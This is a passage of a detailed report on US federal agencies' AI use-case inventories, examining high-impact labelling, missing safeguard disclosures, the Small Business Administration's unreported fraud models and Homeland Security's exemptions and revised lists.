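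The other two are for nursing scholarship and loan repayment programmes, and both are still in development. One would use generative AI to "do the first cut at scoring" applicants' essays. HHS did not even list it as presumed high-impact, although OMB's definition covers access to education.

Agencies with different jobs can label their AI differently without any of them being wrong, so Brookings found stronger evidence of mislabelling in cases where the tool appears to be the same. Two Justice Department offices listed PATTERN, which predicts whether federal prisoners will reoffend and has played a part in decisions on early release, but only one labelled it high-impact. If both entries describe the same use, at least one label is wrong or the rule is too vague to give a single answer. Two Homeland Security bureaus also differed in how they treated AI that does not decide a case alone.

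Agencies marked 110 uses as presumed high-impact but not high-impact after review. These are separate from the 445, but anyone who searches OMB's file for "high-impact" will count both groups by mistake. Many agencies justified the change by saying that the AI's output was not a principal basis for a decision. Wirtschafter called that standard "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, suggested asking whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which she considers much easier to judge. Her test would be harder to evade, but it would also require agencies to assess many minor tools, such as software that puts a claimant's documents in date order.

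Brookings also tried to find out whether the switch from the 2024 labels to "high-impact" had let agencies drop safeguards. The number of uses with a risk label rose from 351 to 445, but their share of the inventory fell from 16.5% to 12.3%. Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years by agency and name. Of those with a risk label in 2024, 175 (85%) kept one and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were Justice Department law enforcement uses, including a tool for sorting threats received by FBI field offices. Eight uses that had no label in 2024 gained one.

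The 85% figure suggests that most agencies carried their labels over, but the comparison covers only 207 of the 351 uses that had a label in 2024. The other 144 had disappeared from the list or changed their names. Matching by name would miss the HHS entry on child-safety reports, for example. A permanent identifier for each use would solve the problem, and OMB's form has a field for one, but Brookings found that agencies including HHS, State, Education and the General Services Administration left it out of their 2025 lists.

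### What agencies said about safeguards

AI Analytics took the answers to eight of the nine safeguard questions in OMB's file and sorted them into four groups. The counts below are for the six safeguards most relevant to people affected by a system.

| Safeguard | Established | In progress | Not applicable | Blank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
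| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Monitoring | 40 | 87 | 0 | 318 |
| Fail-safe | 37 | 81 | 10 | 317 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

About 71% of the answers are blank. Many of these answers were not required, because the questions apply only to deployed uses, but AI Analytics treats the blanks as agencies having "said nothing at all". VA, for example, reported in April 2026 that it had 90 deployed high-impact uses and had just moved four others out of deployment. The other entries, about 120 of its 215 high-impact ones, could be blank without breaking any rule.

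Brookings used the better measure, which covers only deployed uses. It found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information about safeguards, counting "in progress" as missing. That is reasonable for a system already in operation, since a test due before deployment is late if it is still under way.

An "in progress" answer is more informative than a blank because the agency admits that the work is unfinished. "Not applicable" needs more careful reading. One answer agencies gave on appeals was that the law precludes them, which may be a sound reason. But a person whom the system has wrongly flagged cannot appeal, whether the agency calls an appeal "not applicable" or simply has no appeal process. Only 16 of the 445 entries reported an established appeal process.

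A waiver excuses an AI use from a particular safeguard. The Chief AI Officer may grant one only if following the rule would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. Waivers were very rare in the 2025 inventories. One of the few came from the Energy Department, for a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons from past work, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The department waived the tool's independent review but also labelled the tool not high-impact, and tools with that label don't need a waiver.

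Neither Brookings nor AI Analytics breaks the safeguard answers down by agency, but FedScoop's reporting shows that the largest agencies differed widely. VA filled in all nine fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses when it updated its list in April. The FBI had nine such uses in its January list and had not completed the required safeguards for any of them. Even VA's answers are self-reported, and verifying them would require a file review like the one inspectors later did at the Internal Revenue Service.

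### The deadline of April 3, 2026

Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to put the minimum safeguards in place for their high-impact AI or stop using it, and to publish a summary of every waiver. OMB also told them to update their inventories to reflect the changes. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and compared their new inventories with the old ones.

Few agencies could show that all the required safeguards were in place. NASA's spokesperson said its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, but in the updated list the monitoring procedure was still in progress and nobody had completed an independent review. The State Department retired one of its three high-impact uses. The other two met some of the requirements, but their entries had no information about an appeal process. The Labor Department had not given risk levels in its earlier list but now labelled one use high-impact,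 a tool that removes personal information from records. It said it had paused or ended any use that did not meet the standards.

Other agencies removed uses from the group that needed safeguards. Energy changed its two deployed high-impact uses, both versions of Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, to "not high-impact". EPA did the same with a records management system. VA moved four uses back to pre-deployment or retired them. These changes may all have been correct. An office assistant plausibly never belonged in the high-impact group, and the rule requires agencies to take untested systems out of use. But relabelling a system takes far less work than testing it, and either one removes the system from the list of deployed, non-compliant uses. Readers need a saved copy of the earlier inventory to tell which happened.

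Five large departments (Commerce, HHS, Homeland Security, Justice and Transportation) had posted no update when FedScoop published its findings. Some have since posted one, but Justice still had not when FedScoop reported later in the year on the FBI's 139 approved uses. Government shutdowns had disrupted Homeland Security's work in particular, but agencies had a full year's notice, and many of the safeguards had been in OMB's rules since March 2024.

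EPA and NASA updated their lists after the deadline. EPA's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026) includes a spreadsheet dated May 4, and NASA made its update on May 14. OMB's combined file was last updated on April 14, so the government-wide counts do not include these changes. Readers who want the current status of a particular system will also need the agency's own list.

### What became public

Despite these faults, the inventory contains far more detail than it did in 2022. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy group, called the 2024 round "a major leap in government transparency" in *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025). Since 2024, OMB has also published the combined lists in a form that anyone can download and analyse, which let Brookings identify the 32 uses that lost their risk labels.

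The lists have also revealed unexpected systems. The FBI disclosed in the 2023 inventory that it used Amazon's image recognition service, Rekognition, but the Justice Department's list the following year did not include this use. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) drew on the 2025 lists to describe a Palantir system that helps immigration officers find enforcement leads, another that summarises tips from the public, and several Justice Department tools that generate leads for investigators. Reporters could then ask the agencies about each system by name.

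Because the inventory includes uses in development, it sometimes gives the public notice before a system affects anyone. For example, VA listed a pre-deployment project to analyse the sound and language of calls to its crisis line for veterans, intended to improve suicide prevention. Researchers and veterans' groups can then question the evidence for the tool before the department relies on it.

The entries often lack the detail needed to answer such questions. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* (2026) criticizes agencies for typically describing a use in a single sentence with little context, which may lead readers to alarming conclusions. Some of the most frightening-sounding uses are decades old, such as statistical methods for assigning prisoners to security levels. Friedler found that VA's 2024 list explained how the department protected veterans from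 inappropriate uses, but that the 2025 list omitted much of this detail.

Vendor names would help outsiders cross-check the inventory against contract records, but they are often missing. AI Analytics' *Federal AI inventory · Companion register* found that only 115 of the 445 high-impact entries have anything in the vendor field, and some of those contain a placeholder such as "Law Enforcement Sensitive" instead of a company's name.

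## The Small Business Administration, which reported no AI

The Small Business Administration (SBA) backs loans to small firms and helps them win government contracts. In GAO's 2023 desk check of the inventories, SBA was one of three agencies that reported having no AI. A second GAO audit, which ran from September 2024 to May 2026, found that SBA's report was wrong.

The second audit was mainly about how AI could help small firms compete for contracts and research grants, and SBA's inventory was a secondary question. To check the inventory, GAO read the agency's policies and an internal list of AI uses, interviewed officials, and compared the agency's actions with the law and OMB's rules. GAO did not report canvassing SBA's offices or searching its contracts, so it may have missed some omissions.

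### The missing fraud model

SBA used a machine learning model in the Paycheck Protection Program, which lent about $800 billion to businesses during the pandemic and forgave the loans of borrowers who met its conditions. Officials told GAO, however, that from 2021 through 2023 SBA believed it had no AI uses to report. GAO's 2026 report dates the model to 2021, while a March 2025 GAO report on pandemic loan fraud dates it to November 2020.

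According to GAO's 2025 report, SBA first ran an automated screening, which compared loans with public records and a Treasury database and applied fixed rules. About 2 million of the 5.1 million loans from the program's first round received at least one alert. SBA's loan review contractor then trained the model on the results of earlier reviews to rate forgiveness applications by fraud risk. SBA could clear flagged loans in batches if the model rated them low-risk, so a suspicious loan could be cleared without anyone examining it closely.

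SBA missed the model because it had asked only its technology office, the Office of the Chief Information Officer, about AI. A contractor had built the model for a loan program, so the technology staff may not have known about it or may not have thought of it as the agency's own. Agencies must also list AI that contractors develop for them, so SBA should have included it. Since SBA had at least one system and listed none, its inventory was 0% complete in those years.

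In 2024 SBA introduced a central form for collecting AI uses from every office. Its internal list for that year had 21 entries, up from none. Some of these uses may have been new, but the timing of the increase suggests that SBA had previously omitted others besides the fraud model.

### How the false answer came to light

GAO's 2023 desk check had no SBA entries to examine, but some evidence that the agency used AI was soon public. In May 2024 Senator Joni Ernst, the senior Republican on the committee that oversees SBA, compared the agency's empty inventory with its press releases. In one, SBA (2023) had announced that from August 2023 it would use AI and other tools to check every 7(a) and 504 loan for fraud before approval. In another, from the following month, it said it had used "first-of-its-kind artificial intelligence" to help block millions of improper applications for pandemic relief,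 according to FedScoop's *Ernst seeks information about SBA’s artificial intelligence use cases, IT work*. In her letter, quoted in the Senate Small Business Committee's *Ernst exposes SBA’s lack of IT security as the agency pursues AI*, Ernst also mentioned an interview in which SBA's administrator said the agency had embraced AI.

Press releases are weak evidence of what software does, since an agency may call ordinary data analysis "AI" to make it sound more advanced. But the inventory was supposed to cover both planned and current uses, so if the tools SBA announced in May 2023 were AI, they belonged on the list even before they were in use. SBA confirmed to FedScoop that it had received the letter but did not comment further.

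GAO's auditors then came across the fraud model while studying how SBA had policed its pandemic loans. As MeriTalk reported, they noted in March 2025 that the agency had never publicly disclosed its use of machine learning. Ernst and the auditors did not have to rely on SBA's answer about AI, because they started from what the agency had announced or done. Ernst's comparison took far less work than a full audit, and anyone with access to the agency's website could have made it.

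### Twenty-one uses and no explanation

SBA promised on its website to publish an inventory by December 2024. The agency had a list of 21 AI uses by then or soon afterwards, but it published nothing. Officials could not tell GAO why, whether SBA had sent the list to OMB, or whether any policy governed the process. Nobody had documented the key decisions or procedures, and the staff responsible for the inventory had left.

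The post of Chief Information Officer also changed hands several times early in the second Trump administration, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. This turnover helps explain why nobody could account for the missed date afterwards, but not why it was missed, because December 2024 came before the change of administration. Written procedures would have helped with both problems, because new staff would have known that a list was due and auditors could have seen who had decided what. In February 2026 officials told GAO they were still working out how to fill the roles.

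The missing records also make it hard to tell how much AI the agency was running. In March 2025 SBA paused all its AI to review each use against new executive orders and the priorities of its new technology leadership. Officials said that by then SBA had retired, paused or never deployed each of the 21 uses. GAO did not say how many uses were in each group, so the 21 entries could represent many working systems or very few.

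### Seven entries during a pause

SBA published its first inventory on March 12, 2026, six weeks after the deadline. It listed seven projects that the agency had started between June and December 2025. The entries gave operational dates in 2025, but officials told GAO that the projects were at an early stage, had no end users and were not close to full use. They said the pause on AI was therefore still in force. Anyone who relied on the dates alone could have concluded that SBA had seven working systems.

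None of the seven seems to come from the earlier list of 21, since SBA started them after it had paused or dropped everything on that list. At least some of the 21 may also have belonged in the 2025 inventory, because OMB requires agencies to list a retired use for one more year and a paused system still exists. GAO did not raise this possible second gap. OMB's form has no "paused" stage, so an agency has to list a paused system as deployed or retired, or leave it out.

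SBA (2026) also posted a consolidated inventory, the separate table that OMB allows for everyday office software. If employees were using any of those tools, the pause did not cover all AI.

### The missing fraud pilot

On September 28, 2026, SBA's inspector general released advisory 26-15 on the agency's progress in carrying out federal AI requirements. According to FedScoop, the inspector general credited SBA with "initial steps" but found that it had no complete AI strategy, had no process for identifying high-impact uses, and had not convened its AI governance board. In April, officials had told GAO that an AI Governance Council was helping to run small pilots. The council and the board may be separate bodies. If they are the same, officials told GAO that the board was active when SBA had not yet convened it.

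The inspector general also found that the inventory omitted a pilot of a model for detecting fraud in pandemic assistance loans. The model had the same general purpose as the one SBA had failed to report from 2021 to 2023.

FedScoop linked this pilot to a contract with Palantir, a data analytics company, but the passages it quoted from the advisory do not name the company. Public records make the link likely. HigherGov, a database of government contracts, lists a January 2026 order for an "SBA Fraud Prevention Pilot and Bootcamp", worth up to $300,000. The work was projected to end on April 4, according to FedScoop. In July, SBA (2026) announced that it was formalizing a fraud pilot it had launched earlier in the year, which used Palantir software to find fraud in the Paycheck Protection Program and in COVID disaster loans. The purpose, type of loan and timing all fit the pilot in the advisory,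 although SBA could have been running more than one fraud pilot.

If the two are the same, SBA has a partial defence. Its 2025 inventory was due in December, before the agency signed the contract, and new uses can wait for the next annual list. But the inventory also covers uses that an agency is still acquiring, so SBA should have included the pilot if it was already planning it in December. SBA also published its list late, in March, when it could have added a project that began in January.

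HigherGov lists SBA's own Office of the Chief Information Officer as the buyer for the pilot, so that office would have known about it without asking anyone else. The explanation for the first missing model therefore would not apply to this one.

### The dispute over the label

SBA's managers told the inspector general that the pilot was not high-impact, "even though the model would be potentially flagging loans as fraudulent", in the advisory's words. The inspector general believed the pilot met OMB's definition of high-impact.

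The inspector general has a good starting point, because OMB presumes fraud detection to be high-impact. The consequences for borrowers can also be serious. Smith (2026) reported in *SBA Widens Palantir Deployment to Hunt Pandemic Loan Fraud* that SBA had suspended more than 150,000 borrowers over suspected pandemic fraud by July 2026. There is no evidence that the pilot led to any of these suspensions.

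One could defend the managers by pointing to the definition's requirement that the AI's output be "a principal basis" for a decision. If the model only suggests which loans to look at, and an investigator then examines bank records before deciding, the decision would rest mainly on the records. A short pilot might also test the model on old loans without any action against a borrower.

SBA's earlier experience gives this argument some support. After automated screening and manual reviews, the agency referred about 3 million COVID disaster loan applications, loans and advances to the inspector general. The inspector general's staff told GAO that about 2 million of the referrals were not actionable, for reasons such as missing data, duplicates and incorrect information. A flag was often not enough to start an investigation, let alone decide a case. The figures are also a reason to test a new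 fraud model carefully, because a poor one could put many honest borrowers under suspicion.

The inspector general has the better argument on the evidence available. Given OMB's presumption, SBA has to show that its model is an exception. SBA's written notice to the Chief AI Officer could settle the main factual question of what its staff do after the model flags a loan.

SBA's review process has a weakness because Hartley Caldwell is both Chief Information Officer and Chief AI Officer. If the pilot is the Palantir project, the official who reviews its risk label also heads the office that bought the software.

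A high-impact label would have added little paperwork during the pilot, because the inventory's safeguard questions apply only to fully deployed systems. The label matters more now that SBA has moved beyond the pilot.

### Recommendations and bills

GAO's one recommendation on the inventory was that SBA set up policies and procedures for reporting AI uses, assign responsibility for the work, and document key decisions. SBA agreed and had no comments on the draft. GAO listed the recommendation as open when it released the report in May 2026.

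The inspector general made six recommendations in September:

- finish the AI governance board's charter and bring officials together to manage the work;
- complete and publish an AI strategy and compliance plans;
- create a process for reviewing and updating policies on technology, data, privacy and cybersecurity;
- adopt a policy on generative AI, with safeguards;
- create and follow a process for collecting all AI uses, and update the inventory at least once a year;
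- develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses.

The inspector general recommended that SBA collect all AI uses, although SBA had told GAO that it introduced an agency-wide form for this purpose in 2024. Either the agency had stopped using the form or the form was not enough. SBA agreed to all six recommendations, and the inspector general will close them once the agency provides evidence that it has carried them out. Douglas Robertson, SBA's deputy chief information officer, acknowledged in a reply that the agency had not met every OMB requirement and said it was working on the necessary structures.

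Representative Hillary Scholten, one of the two members of Congress to whom GAO addressed its report, introduced the *SBA AI Adoption Reporting Act of 2026* on the day GAO published it. The bill would legally require SBA to follow GAO's recommendation and to send Congress a plan for doing so within 45 days. The plan would have to cover who collects and publishes the list and how the agency documents its decisions, so the bill deals directly with the lost records.

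The other bill, H.R. 8881, has advanced further. The House Small Business Committee approved it unanimously in May, according to FedScoop's *House lawmakers seek more AI transparency from the SBA*, and the full House passed it in June. It would require SBA to report annually to the House and Senate small business committees on its use of AI and machine learning. FedScoop's *House passes bill to force SBA's hand on AI reporting* explains that the report would cover the risks and benefits of each use, whether it needs human involvement, and whether the tool meets a real need. This would give Congress more detail about the systems SBA knows it has. But SBA would write the report, so if it again failed to ask the offices that run its loan programs, the report would also omit their AI.

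## The Department of Homeland Security's inventory under four tests

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), unlike the Small Business Administration, has published an AI inventory every year since 2022. The list grew from 21 uses that year to 238 in the 2025 round. Many of these uses affect people directly, because DHS includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which detains and deports people, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP). It also includes the agencies that screen air passengers and decide applications for immigration benefits. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) counted 86 law enforcement uses among the 238, of which DHS labelled 35 high-impact.

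Outsiders have tested the Department of Homeland Security's AI inventory in four ways. Auditors checked its entries, lawyers obtained internal records to compare with it, critics challenged its risk labels, and reporters compared successive versions.

### An entry that was not AI

In September 2022, GAO began an audit of DHS's use of AI for cybersecurity, which it published in February 2024 as GAO-24-106246. The auditors chose what to study from the 2022 inventory, which had two cybersecurity entries. Both belonged to a service that CISA, the department's cybersecurity agency, runs to share information about cyber threats. One tool flags personal information in the reports that companies and governments submit, for an analyst to remove. The other, Automated Scoring and Feedback, adds a score for how much confidence to place in a report.

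GAO was examining how well CISA managed these tools and initially assumed that both were AI. In July 2023, after several interviews and document requests, CISA staff told the auditors that they did not consider the scoring tool to be AI. They also said they did not understand how to remove it from the list, and it was still listed that November.

The office of DHS's Chief Technology Officer received 79 submissions for the 2022 list and published 21. It removed, for example, pure research projects and uses that a bureau had marked as sensitive. It also checked the descriptions against the legal definition of AI and spoke to the bureaus' experts. But it relied on the bureaus to decide whether a tool was AI, and on ordinary reviews of technology purchases that did not address that question. Some bureaus did not reply when the office asked them to revise an entry.

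The office defended the scoring tool's entry by arguing that the tool met the broad definition of AI in the 2020 executive order. That is possible, since the definition covers much more than machine learning, so the error was partly a disagreement about what counts as AI. Two entries are also too few to estimate how many of the other 19 were wrong. But DHS later acknowledged a wider problem. In *AI at DHS*, Hysen (2024) wrote as the department's Chief AI Officer that earlier inventories had included technologies that were not AI and ideas that nobody had put into practice.

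GAO did not report checking the 58 submissions that DHS left out. These exclusions mattered more to the public than the surplus entry, because readers of the published list could not see them.

In October 2024 DHS issued guidance for a fuller review. Each bureau now has an inventory manager, who is responsible for the accuracy of its entries and must consult senior AI officials and people who know each tool before deciding whether to include it. A DHS Inventory Lead then reviews the submissions for completeness and accuracy. GAO closed its recommendation because of this guidance. The new process requires someone to check whether a tool is AI, but everyone who does so works for the department.

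GAO had also found required information missing from the department's 2022 and 2023 lists. In February 2026 it found that the list DHS published in January contained the required information, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (2026). This was a real improvement on the 2024 list. New America's *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* found that 63% of the 2024 entries did not indicate whether the use involved personal information, although most of those were new or retired projects.

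Hendrix (2026) estimated in *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts* that more than 80% of the risk management fields in the same list were empty, which seems to conflict with GAO's finding. Both can be right, because the safeguard questions apply only to deployed high-impact uses, and 183 of the 238 entries (77%) did not have the high-impact label. DHS could therefore meet the form's requirements without telling readers anything about the safeguards on most of its AI. GAO's finding also did not cover the systems' accuracy or effects.

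### ICE's internal records and its public list

On October 4, 2024, Pangea Legal Services, Mijente and the immigrant rights organisation Just Futures Law sued DHS and its agencies. Just Futures Law's page *Reining in AI Surveillance* says the groups asked the court to order the release of records on the agencies' use of AI. Readers can check the inventory against the records that followed, which DHS had not written for the public.

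ICE had roughly 42 AI tools in May 2024, according to Mackler's *Immigration as a Test Case for Executive AI Governance* (2026). Only 23 were in the public inventory at the time, or about 55%, which is only a rough measure of the inventory's completeness.

Mackler gives the two totals but doesn't say how many tools appear in both. If only 20 of the 23 public tools were among the 42, the public list would contain 48% of the internal one. The rules also allowed ICE to leave out research projects and sensitive systems. If 10 of the 42 were exempt and the other 32 included all 23 public tools, the public list would be 72% complete. DHS had already published only 21 of 79 submissions in 2022, so a gap between the internal and public lists does not in itself prove that anyone broke the rules.

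The two lists may also count different things. A product could be one item in an internal record of "tools" but several use cases in the inventory. Even the department's public totals are uncertain. For 2023, GAO counted 41 uses in one report and 50 in its cybersecurity audit, while Hysen gave a total of 67.

Whether a tool belongs in either total can depend on the definition of AI. ICE's Risk Classification Assessment recommends whether to detain someone after an immigration arrest, and an officer and a supervisor then decide. DHS left it out of the inventory because it only automates rules that people wrote. OMB's definition supports the omission, but the tool can affect a person's liberty far more than many of the listed tools. Shah (2025), who directs Just Futures Law, also found in *Five Findings from an Analysis* that DHS had marked some uses as "retired" only because it had decided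 they were not AI. Readers could easily have thought the department had stopped using them.

Most of these problems could make 55% too low. The figure could also be too high, because ICE staff presumably compiled the internal records as well. A tool that a field office never reported to headquarters would be missing from both lists.

CBP's totals are much closer. The same records show about 75 systems, 62 of them active, and its public page now lists roughly 60 active uses. But the two counts come from different years and may not cover the same systems, since CBP could have retired some tools and added others in between.

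### Estimating how many tools are on neither list

Two overlapping lists can give a rough estimate of how many items both have missed. Ecologists use the method to count fish. They mark and release a first catch, then see how many fish in a second catch have marks. Applied to AI tools, the formula is:

> estimated total = first list × second list ÷ tools on both lists

Nobody has published how many of ICE's 23 public tools are also among the 42 in its internal records, but suppose for illustration that 20 are. The internal records would then include 87% of the public list. If they include the same share of all ICE's tools, the formula gives a total of about 48 (42 × 23 ÷ 20). The two lists together would name 45 different tools (42 + 23 − 20), so about three would be on neither. The public list would be about 48% complete (23 ÷ 48).

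The method works only if being on one list does not make a tool more likely to be on the other. ICE's lists probably do not meet this condition. The same bureau produced both, so a well-known tool is likely to appear on both, while software that one office bought for itself may appear on neither. This would make the overlap too large and the estimate too small, because the formula divides by the overlap.

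The error can be large. If ICE really had 80 tools, two unrelated lists of 42 and 23 would share about 12, and the formula would correctly estimate about 80. If the lists were related and shared 20, the formula would give 48 and miss 32 tools. If ICE had copied its public list from the internal one, all 23 tools would be on both and the estimate would be exactly 42, no matter how many tools ICE had forgotten.

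A second list from a different source, such as contracts or privacy assessments, would give a better estimate, but DHS's records make this harder than it should be. Shah found that some contract numbers in the 2024 inventory did not match any purchase. Privacy assessments can also be approved after a tool is already in use. According to Mackler, the litigation records show that US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) expanded a tool called Asylum Text Analytics nationwide before the department had approved its privacy assessment. A search of approved assessments at that point would have missed the tool, which flags asylum applications for extra scrutiny.

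Journalists have sometimes provided the second source. In May 2025, officers at ICE and CBP began using Mobile Fortify, a phone app that matches faces and fingerprints against government records. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) noted that the news site 404 Media reported on the app before DHS listed it in January 2026. DHS had revised its inventory in July 2025 without adding it. Annual reporting allows this sort of delay, but officers used face recognition on people in the street for eight months before the inventory listed the app.

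### The inspector general's audit

DHS's inspector general compared the internal and public inventories for the whole department in an audit released in early 2025. According to EconoTimes, the auditors found that DHS had kept 66 uses listed on the internal inventory out of its public reporting without a formal justification. Nextgov reported that one was ICE's facial recognition system. The department's entire 2023 public inventory had 67 uses.

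This is stronger evidence of under-reporting than the figures for ICE, because the auditors considered whether DHS had justified the omissions. An agency may have a good reason to leave a tool out, but unless it records that reason, nobody can tell whether the omission was deliberate or a mistake.

At least some of the 66 have probably since become public. Hysen wrote in December 2024 that the department had reviewed its undisclosed uses again and could now reveal something about every use that OMB's rules covered. It had also searched for uses that nobody had listed. The new inventory had 158 active uses, and the form had grown from 17 fields to 54.

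The audit also covered how DHS governs its AI. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reported that the inspector general praised the department for appointing a Chief AI Officer, reviewing its bureaus' inventories and setting up working groups, but identified 20 areas for improvement. Biometric Update's *DHS’s compliance with AI privacy, civil liberties requirements lacking, IG says* quotes the auditors as writing that "more action is needed". Mackler adds that DHS had not adequately documented how it tests systems for effects on privacy and civil rights.

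The department relied on vendors' assessments of their own commercial generative AI tools and did little validation itself, according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*. A bureau could therefore repeat a vendor's assurance on the inventory form without anyone at DHS testing it.

### Forty-nine exemptions

In the January 2026 list, DHS labelled 55 uses high-impact and 134 not high-impact. It classified the other 49 as presumed high-impact under OMB's rules but not high-impact after review. FedScoop's lower figures of 51, 108 and 46 cover only active uses.

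DHS has less than 7% of the entries in the federal inventory but about 45% of the 110 uses that agencies exempted in this way. This is partly because much of its work falls into categories that OMB presumes to be high-impact, such as law enforcement and biometrics. DHS also exempted many uses under the previous administration. In 2024 it applied a risk label to 39 uses and exempted 27 others, or 41% of the two groups combined. In the 2025 round the exempt share was 49 of 104, or 47%. The definition changed between the two years, so the increase is weak evidence of a change in DHS's practice.

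Hysen described how DHS made these decisions in 2024. A senior official in each bureau reviewed its AI with lawyers and technical experts and proposed labels. The department's technology, privacy and civil rights offices checked the proposals, and Hysen made the final decision. Hendrix reports that the administration has since severely reduced the civil rights office, so its check is probably weaker now.

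Hysen applied the definition to CBP's surveillance towers on the border, for example. The towers' AI distinguishes people from other objects of similar shape, and agents review every alert before acting. He decided the AI was not a principal basis for decisions affecting anyone's rights. He said he would change his mind if the model predicted who was a smuggler, or if its alerts sent out agents automatically. He told CBP to apply the safeguards anyway because of public interest in the towers.

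Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* objects that the towers exist to start a process that ends with agents finding and detaining people. It also points out that the rule refers to "a principal basis", so an output can qualify without being the main reason for a decision. That reading is sound, but it does not alone establish how important an alert is once an agent has looked at the picture.

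Hysen gave a different answer for Hurricane Score, which ICE introduced in February 2019. The model rated people from one to five on the risk that they would abscond while ICE monitored them outside detention. The score did not itself recommend detention or surveillance, but Hysen labelled it rights-impacting because it was one of many factors that officers considered in their decisions.

The label triggered a review, in which Hysen's team found that ICE was not testing the model enough for bias. New tests compared the scores with what people actually did and found no meaningful difference in accuracy by age, gender or nationality. But the tests did not address every risk. According to Mackler, the model took into account how intensively ICE was already monitoring someone, so closer supervision could raise a person's score, which could then justify even closer supervision.

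### ELITE

The most disputed of the 49 exemptions covers ELITE (Enhanced Lead Identification & Targeting for Enforcement), which Palantir supplied to ICE. According to the inventory, ELITE uses generative AI to extract addresses from records such as warrants and criminal histories. Officers then review the leads and decide what to do. DHS exempted the tool because its outputs "are limited to normalized address data" and are not a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on individuals.

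Other sources describe a more powerful tool. According to a user guide that 404 Media obtained and Hendrix summarises, ELITE maps people whom ICE might deport, provides a dossier on each, and gives a confidence score for their current address. Its data come from the Department of Health and Human Services and other sources. 404 Media's *Immigrant Rights Lawyers File Lawsuit Over Palantir’s ELITE* reports an ICE official's testimony that the agency uses the tool to choose neighbourhoods to raid. *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) cites sworn testimony and reporting that officers use it to find "target rich" areas.

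The department's reasoning is plausible for the use it listed. If an officer already has a warrant for a named person and ELITE only finds the address, the warrant is the main reason for the arrest. The same reasoning does not work for ELITE's map. An officer who sends a team to a street because the map shows many potential targets there is relying mainly on ELITE's output.

The current definition depends on whether a decision has a significant effect on civil rights, privacy, safety and the like, and a raid can have that effect even on people who were never on the map. A possible defence is that choosing a neighbourhood is not a decision about any particular person. This had some support under the 2024 definition of rights-impacting AI, which covered decisions "concerning a specific individual or entity".

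DHS also emphasises human review, both for ELITE and for other exempt tools. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, calls this defence a fallacy. OMB's rules partly support her, since a human decision-maker does not in itself make a use exempt. As Just Security notes, there is also good evidence that people tend to defer to automated results. The exemption is hard to reconcile with the department's treatment of Hurricane Score, which received the label even though it too only informed officers' decisions.

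The inventory's error may therefore be a missing entry as much as a wrong label. If ICE uses ELITE both to clean up addresses and to choose areas for raids, choosing raid areas is a separate use that needs its own entry and label. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues found little public information on the tool's accuracy, its exact data sources, how ICE trains its officers to use it, or what part it plays in stops and arrests. Just Futures Law has sued for records that could provide some of this information.

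### The January and July 2026 lists compared

DHS posted a revised inventory in July 2026, months after OMB's April deadline for putting safeguards in place. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026) compared it with the January version. The main changes were these:

| Use | January 2026 | July 2026 | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traveler Self-Service Mobile Identity (CBP) | High-impact, safeguard fields filled in | Presumed high-impact but exempt, fields blank | None |
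| Consular Consolidated Database (USCIS) | High-impact | Presumed high-impact but exempt | Works as a search function, not a principal basis for decisions |
| License Plate Capture and Analysis (ICE) | High-impact, safeguards "in progress" | Moved back to pilot, fields blank | None |
| Real-Time Language Translation (ICE) | Pre-deployment | Deployed, with a start date of June 2025 | – |
| Answer Engine (passenger screening) | Not high-impact | High-impact, safeguards described | None |
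| AskTSA (sorts passengers' questions) | Listed | Removed | None |
| Hurricane Score (ICE) | High-impact | Retired | – |
| Résumé screening (ICE) | High-impact | Retired | – |

The change to CBP's identity tool is the most troubling. CBP answered the questions about safeguards, then erased its answers when it lowered the tool's label. The lower label may be correct, but the January answers would have helped readers judge whether it is. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that entries lose detail as soon as DHS lowers its assessment of the risk, even though a downgrade is the decision that most needs explaining.

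According to DHS, the licence-plate tool became operational in September 2025, so it had been running for months when ICE reclassified it as a pilot. OMB exempts pilots from the minimum safeguards only if they are limited in scale and duration, and even then agencies should apply the safeguards where practicable. ICE may have reduced the tool to a genuine trial, but it doesn't say so in the revised entry. The deleted answers had all been "in progress", so readers lost little information about safeguards, but they did lose ICE's acknowledgement that the work was unfinished.

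The translation tool shows a limit of GAO's February finding. DHS had filled in the tool's stage field in January, but incorrectly, because ICE had already been using the tool for about seven months. GAO's check for required information would not have caught this error, which also let ICE skip the safeguard questions. ICE uses the tool in immigration interviews, where a mistranslation could damage someone's case. The new entry is otherwise good. It names Microsoft's technology and describes the risks and how ICE is dealing with them, and Bowman praised it as an example of what disclosure should look like.

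DHS gave no reason for removing AskTSA, which it had used since December 2024. If the department had stopped using it, the list should still have shown it as retired. DHS may instead have decided that it was not AI or moved it to the separate table for everyday software, but a reader cannot tell which of these happened.

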